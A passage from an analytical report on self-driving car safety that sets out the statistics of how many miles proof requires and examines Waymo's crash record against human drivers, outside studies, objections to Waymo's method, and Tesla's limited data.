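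Without extra training, AI models cannot yet replace people in judging driving plans. When Sun and colleagues asked two general-purpose models whether a plan added a danger, the models did little better than guessing. A small model trained on human labels was right 83% of the time, but it had also learned the labellers' preferences.

Dropping scenes that people disagree about makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes some of the hardest cases. The recorded driver is not always a reliable standard either. In Waymo's collection, the driver is sometimes a person and sometimes Waymo's own software.

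These problems affect comparisons between planners less, as long as the same people judge every planner on the same scenes. The absolute figures are less reliable, because stricter labellers would have found added dangers in more than 65% of Poutine's plans, and more lenient ones in fewer.

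## The crash record of driverless cars, and how many miles proof takes

Tests on collections of rare scenes can show where driving software fails, but measuring how often it hurts people requires real traffic. Waymo's driverless cars have now driven far enough for a fair comparison with human drivers on injuries, though not yet on deaths. Their record is the strongest evidence that a system that does well in demonstrations can become reliable.

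### How many miles proof takes

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that it was safer than human drivers. They started from the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles.

Suppose a fleet has a chance *F* of a fatal failure in any one mile, so that its reliability is *R* = 1 − *F*. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is *Rⁿ*. To show with confidence *C* that the fleet's death rate is no higher than *F*, it must drive without a death for

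*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Human drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *R*, the chance of driving a mile without a death, is 0.9999999891. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least this reliable, they would have to drive about 275 million miles (*n*) without a death. The rule of three gives the same answer. In 2016 Google's project had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Even 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

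A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 580 million. And this shows only that the fleet is no worse than people. To show that it is somewhat better, a company needs

*n* = *λ*₁ × ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) / (*λ*₀ − *λ*₁))²

Here *λ*₀ is the human death rate and *λ*₁ is the fleet's. Setting *z*₁ to 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly calling the fleet safer at 5%, and setting *z*₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the fleet's death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, *n* comes to 11.3 billion miles.

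So many miles are needed because luck can hide small differences in safety. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause 3 deaths on average and the safer fleet 2.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Over 11.3 billion miles, the averages are 124 and 99. Chance typically moves the fleet's count by about 10 in either direction, so a gap of 25 is unlikely to be luck. For a fleet only 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock estimate the required distance at 215 billion miles.

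| Miles needed to show that a fleet's rate is | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No higher than people's, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% lower than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release, and that still holds. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week, and at that pace 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. But the required distance falls quickly if the cars are much safer than human drivers. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have about an 87% chance of showing within 580 million miles that it was safer.

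The death rate for human drivers also varies. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the distance needed for proof falls from 275 million miles to about 224 million.

A critic of the calculation objects that nobody judges a car by its miles alone. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, argues that engineers should ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had from design and testing. Suppose a car is either good, with 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 2, and drives 100 million miles without a death. Someone who was 90% sure the car was good can now be 98% sure, but someone who was 10% sure can be only 40% sure. Because the result depends so much on prior confidence, the critic still finds strong claims hard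 to prove.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

According to Waymo's safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove about 92 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences.

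| Crashes causing | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag to open in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Human drivers would have had 58 crashes, so luck cannot explain the fleet's three. But three is a small count, and the fleet's true average could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

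Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave an earlier version of these figures in a 2026 talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to Summify's summary of the talk, *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, he cited more than 220 million miles and 17 times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Both figures match those Waymo (2026) published in June for driving up to the end of March, which showed 94% fewer such crashes, or about one-seventeenth as many. The cars drove roughly 50 million more miles in the next three months, and the reductions barely changed.

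### How Waymo counts

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires of every company running automated cars. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to anyone inside or outside the Waymo car. For human drivers, it uses police records and state mileage figures from the same counties, leaving out freeways. Because crashes are more common on dense city streets, it gives more weight in the human figures to the districts where its cars drive most.

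Waymo must report any crash in which someone alleges an injury, whereas NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury figure to make up for this, but does not adjust the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

Comparisons of robotaxi and human crash rates can easily be off by a factor of nearly two. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. A robotaxi fleet's rate is calculated the second way, because its operator counts the fleet's own cars and miles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look much worse than it was.

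Waymo's cars avoid the kinds of crash one would expect of software that never gets drunk or looks at a phone. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with 93 for human drivers. The smallest gain is in rear-end crashes, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers, and in many of Waymo's the Waymo car was the one in front.

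### Checks by outsiders

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them to the police. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo car.

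Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% fewer. With 64 crashes, the margin of error on that reduction runs from about 60% to 76%. The cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The 40% figure counts against the suspicion that robotaxis provoke such crashes by braking sharply.

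IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin Waymo did 4% worse on a small sample. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different crashes and periods, but the benchmark probably also contributes to the gap. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area and did not adjust for the dense streets where Waymo's cars mostly worked, which would make Waymo look worse.

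IIHS still relied on the companies' own crash descriptions, which leave things out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the descriptions of 2,450 crashes from all the companies that file reports. Among crashes where the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, the model judged 47% not worth reporting to the police, nearly always because the description never mentioned the police. The wording also favoured the automated cars. In 26 crashes the damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified this from the text in only 7.

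This could have affected the IIHS result. Jang notes that police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the IIHS team excluded as too minor. If the same share of Waymo's excluded driverless crashes involved police, adding them would raise its count from 64 to about 110 and cut the reduction from 68% to about 45%. That assumption is harsh, because police often attend a crash without filing a report, and even then Waymo's crash rate would be well below that of human drivers.

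Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence, because they come from the people who suffered the damage. Studies by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Against recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so older cars in the comparison account for little of Waymo's advantage.

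### What the objections change

Waymo's cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt when they crash. Jang found that nobody was in the car in 52% of driverless crashes. Of the more serious driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, compared with 44% of those with someone on board and 66% of comparable crashes by human drivers. Jang concludes that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in severity between driverless and human crashes.

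Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. That is a strong answer, but the injury figure does need to be adjusted down. The table applies Jang's ratio to Waymo's injury crashes and also removes the correction for unreported crashes.

| Assumption | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| Waymo's own method | 82% |
| People report every injury crash to the police | 74% |
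| Every Waymo car has someone on board | 72% |
| Both | 59% |

The last row is deliberately unfair to Waymo because it doesn't correct for the injuries that people certainly leave unreported. Waymo claims on its website that "at least 841 people" have avoided injury. Its data page counts 841 fewer injury crashes, but without that correction the number would be about 510.

Critics also say that Waymo chose easy places. Comparing its cars with human drivers in the same districts answers much of this criticism, but it doesn't account for weather. Waymo pauses its service in some storms, while the human figures include those days. If 5% of human driving takes place in weather that stops Waymo's service, and crashes are twice as common then, excluding those miles would lower the human crash rate by about 5% and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 81%. Time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo,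 because crashes are more common late at night and Waymo runs around the clock, but Waymo lacks the human mileage data to adjust for it.

The choice of area restricts where the result applies more than it biases the result. Waymo's cities have little snow, and its comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about the freeways that California barred the cars from in November 2026.

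Another complaint is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in figures Kalra and Paddock cite. If the same share held for serious-injury crashes, removing the alcohol-related ones would cut the human total from 58 to 34, and Waymo's three crashes would still be 91% fewer.

The objectors' case is strongest on deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, and even 271 million miles without a death would have fallen just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. A death counts even when another driver causes the crash. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figure but does not report them separately, and says it has not yet driven enough to do so. It cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these,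 its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulations of known crashes cannot include new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

When some experts asked for more miles, Victor, a Waymo safety researcher, told NBC Bay Area that this was a way of "putting doubt into people's minds". The injury record has since supported him, but Waymo's own caution about its record on deaths supports the experts.

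The record also does not show how the software would perform without human help. Remote staff respond too slowly to prevent a collision at a junction, so their help can hardly account for most of the result, but they could still prevent some crashes by keeping cars out of danger.

Waymo runs the analysis and supplies the mileage itself. It has published the crash identifiers and the miles so that others can repeat the work, and it uses peer-reviewed methods. Outsiders cannot check the miles, but Waymo's cars would need to have driven less than a fifth of the stated distance for their injury rate to match that of human drivers.

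### Tesla's robotaxis and driver assistance

No such comparison is possible for Tesla's robotaxis. According to IIHS, only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate from the eight Cybercab crashes.

Tesla claims 380,000 unsupervised miles with no notable incidents. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have about 1.4 injury crashes in 380,000 miles and a 24% chance of having none. So even if "notable" covers every injury, Tesla's record is still too short to show that its robotaxis are safer than people, as Waymo's was at the same distance.

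Tesla has far more miles from customers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but those miles measure the software and the driver together. Suppose the software alone would crash once every 5,000 miles, and an attentive driver prevents 49 of every 50 crashes. The pair would then crash once every 250,000 miles, about the same as the human drivers in the IIHS study, even though the software alone would be 50 times worse. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on and may well favour easy roads, which would lower the crash rate. But IIHS warns that supervising a machine is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much, so the pair may crash more often than the software would with an alert driver.

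Dolgov goes further and believes that cars needing human supervision will never naturally evolve into robotaxis, according to the page for his March 2026 Cheeky Pint interview, *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*. Waymo has an obvious interest in that view. Tesla's unsupervised miles are some evidence against it, but there are far too few of them to settle the matter.

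### Three readings of the record

In George and Dolgov (2024), *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver*, Dolgov said that with current AI "you can have a great demo, like almost out of the box", and that the hard problems lie in the last tiny fraction of cases. According to Summify's account of the 2026 talk, he estimated that a working demonstration is at most 1% of the work and put the rest at about 15 years.

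Dolgov and Karpathy disagree about how much work each extra nine of reliability takes. Karpathy thinks each takes about the same amount, so a demonstration that earns the first nine would be 1% of the work only if the product needed a hundred nines. Dolgov, again by Summify's account, thinks each nine takes ten times the effort of the last, so a demonstration is about 1% of the effort of reaching just three nines. It took a larger share of the time, since Google's team finished its ten clean routes in about 18 months of what is now a 17-year project, but about a dozen people began the project and far more have worked on it since.

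Dolgov bases his claim that Waymo has done the other 99% of the work on its crash rates, which support him for injuries on city streets in mild climates. His case is weaker for freeways and floods, where Waymo has had to withdraw its cars. Driverless taxis did arrive, as people who rode in Google's early cars expected, but many years later than they thought.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company iRobot, would rather judge driverless cars by how often people have to step in. All seven companies that Senator Markey asked for this number refused to give it. If Waymo's cars need help once in 10,000 miles, they are autonomous in the ordinary sense. If they need it every few miles, the crash record reflects the work of a large team of people and machines, and the service could stall whenever those people are out of reach, as it did in San Francisco's blackout. Passengers would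 be equally safe from injury in either case, so the crash rate cannot show how autonomous the cars are.

Koopman accepts that averages matter but argues that a good average does not excuse a known hazard. Waymo's record in Austin shows how the two can coexist. By June 2026 its cars had driven 21 million miles there without a serious-injury crash, a distance over which human drivers would have had three or four. But by January of that year, Waymo's cars had illegally passed at least 24 stopped school buses. None of those incidents hurt anyone, so none appears in the injury figures, and a driver could pass stopped buses for years before a child stepped out at the wrong moment.

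Waymo cites a RAND study which found that putting slightly safer cars on the road early prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That is a good argument for running the service, but it does little to justify leaving a known fault in place, because Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses and gone on driving everywhere else. Koopman's reading depends on when Waymo learned of each hazard, what it could have done at once, and how long it took to act. The dates are in the recall filings and the school district's letters.
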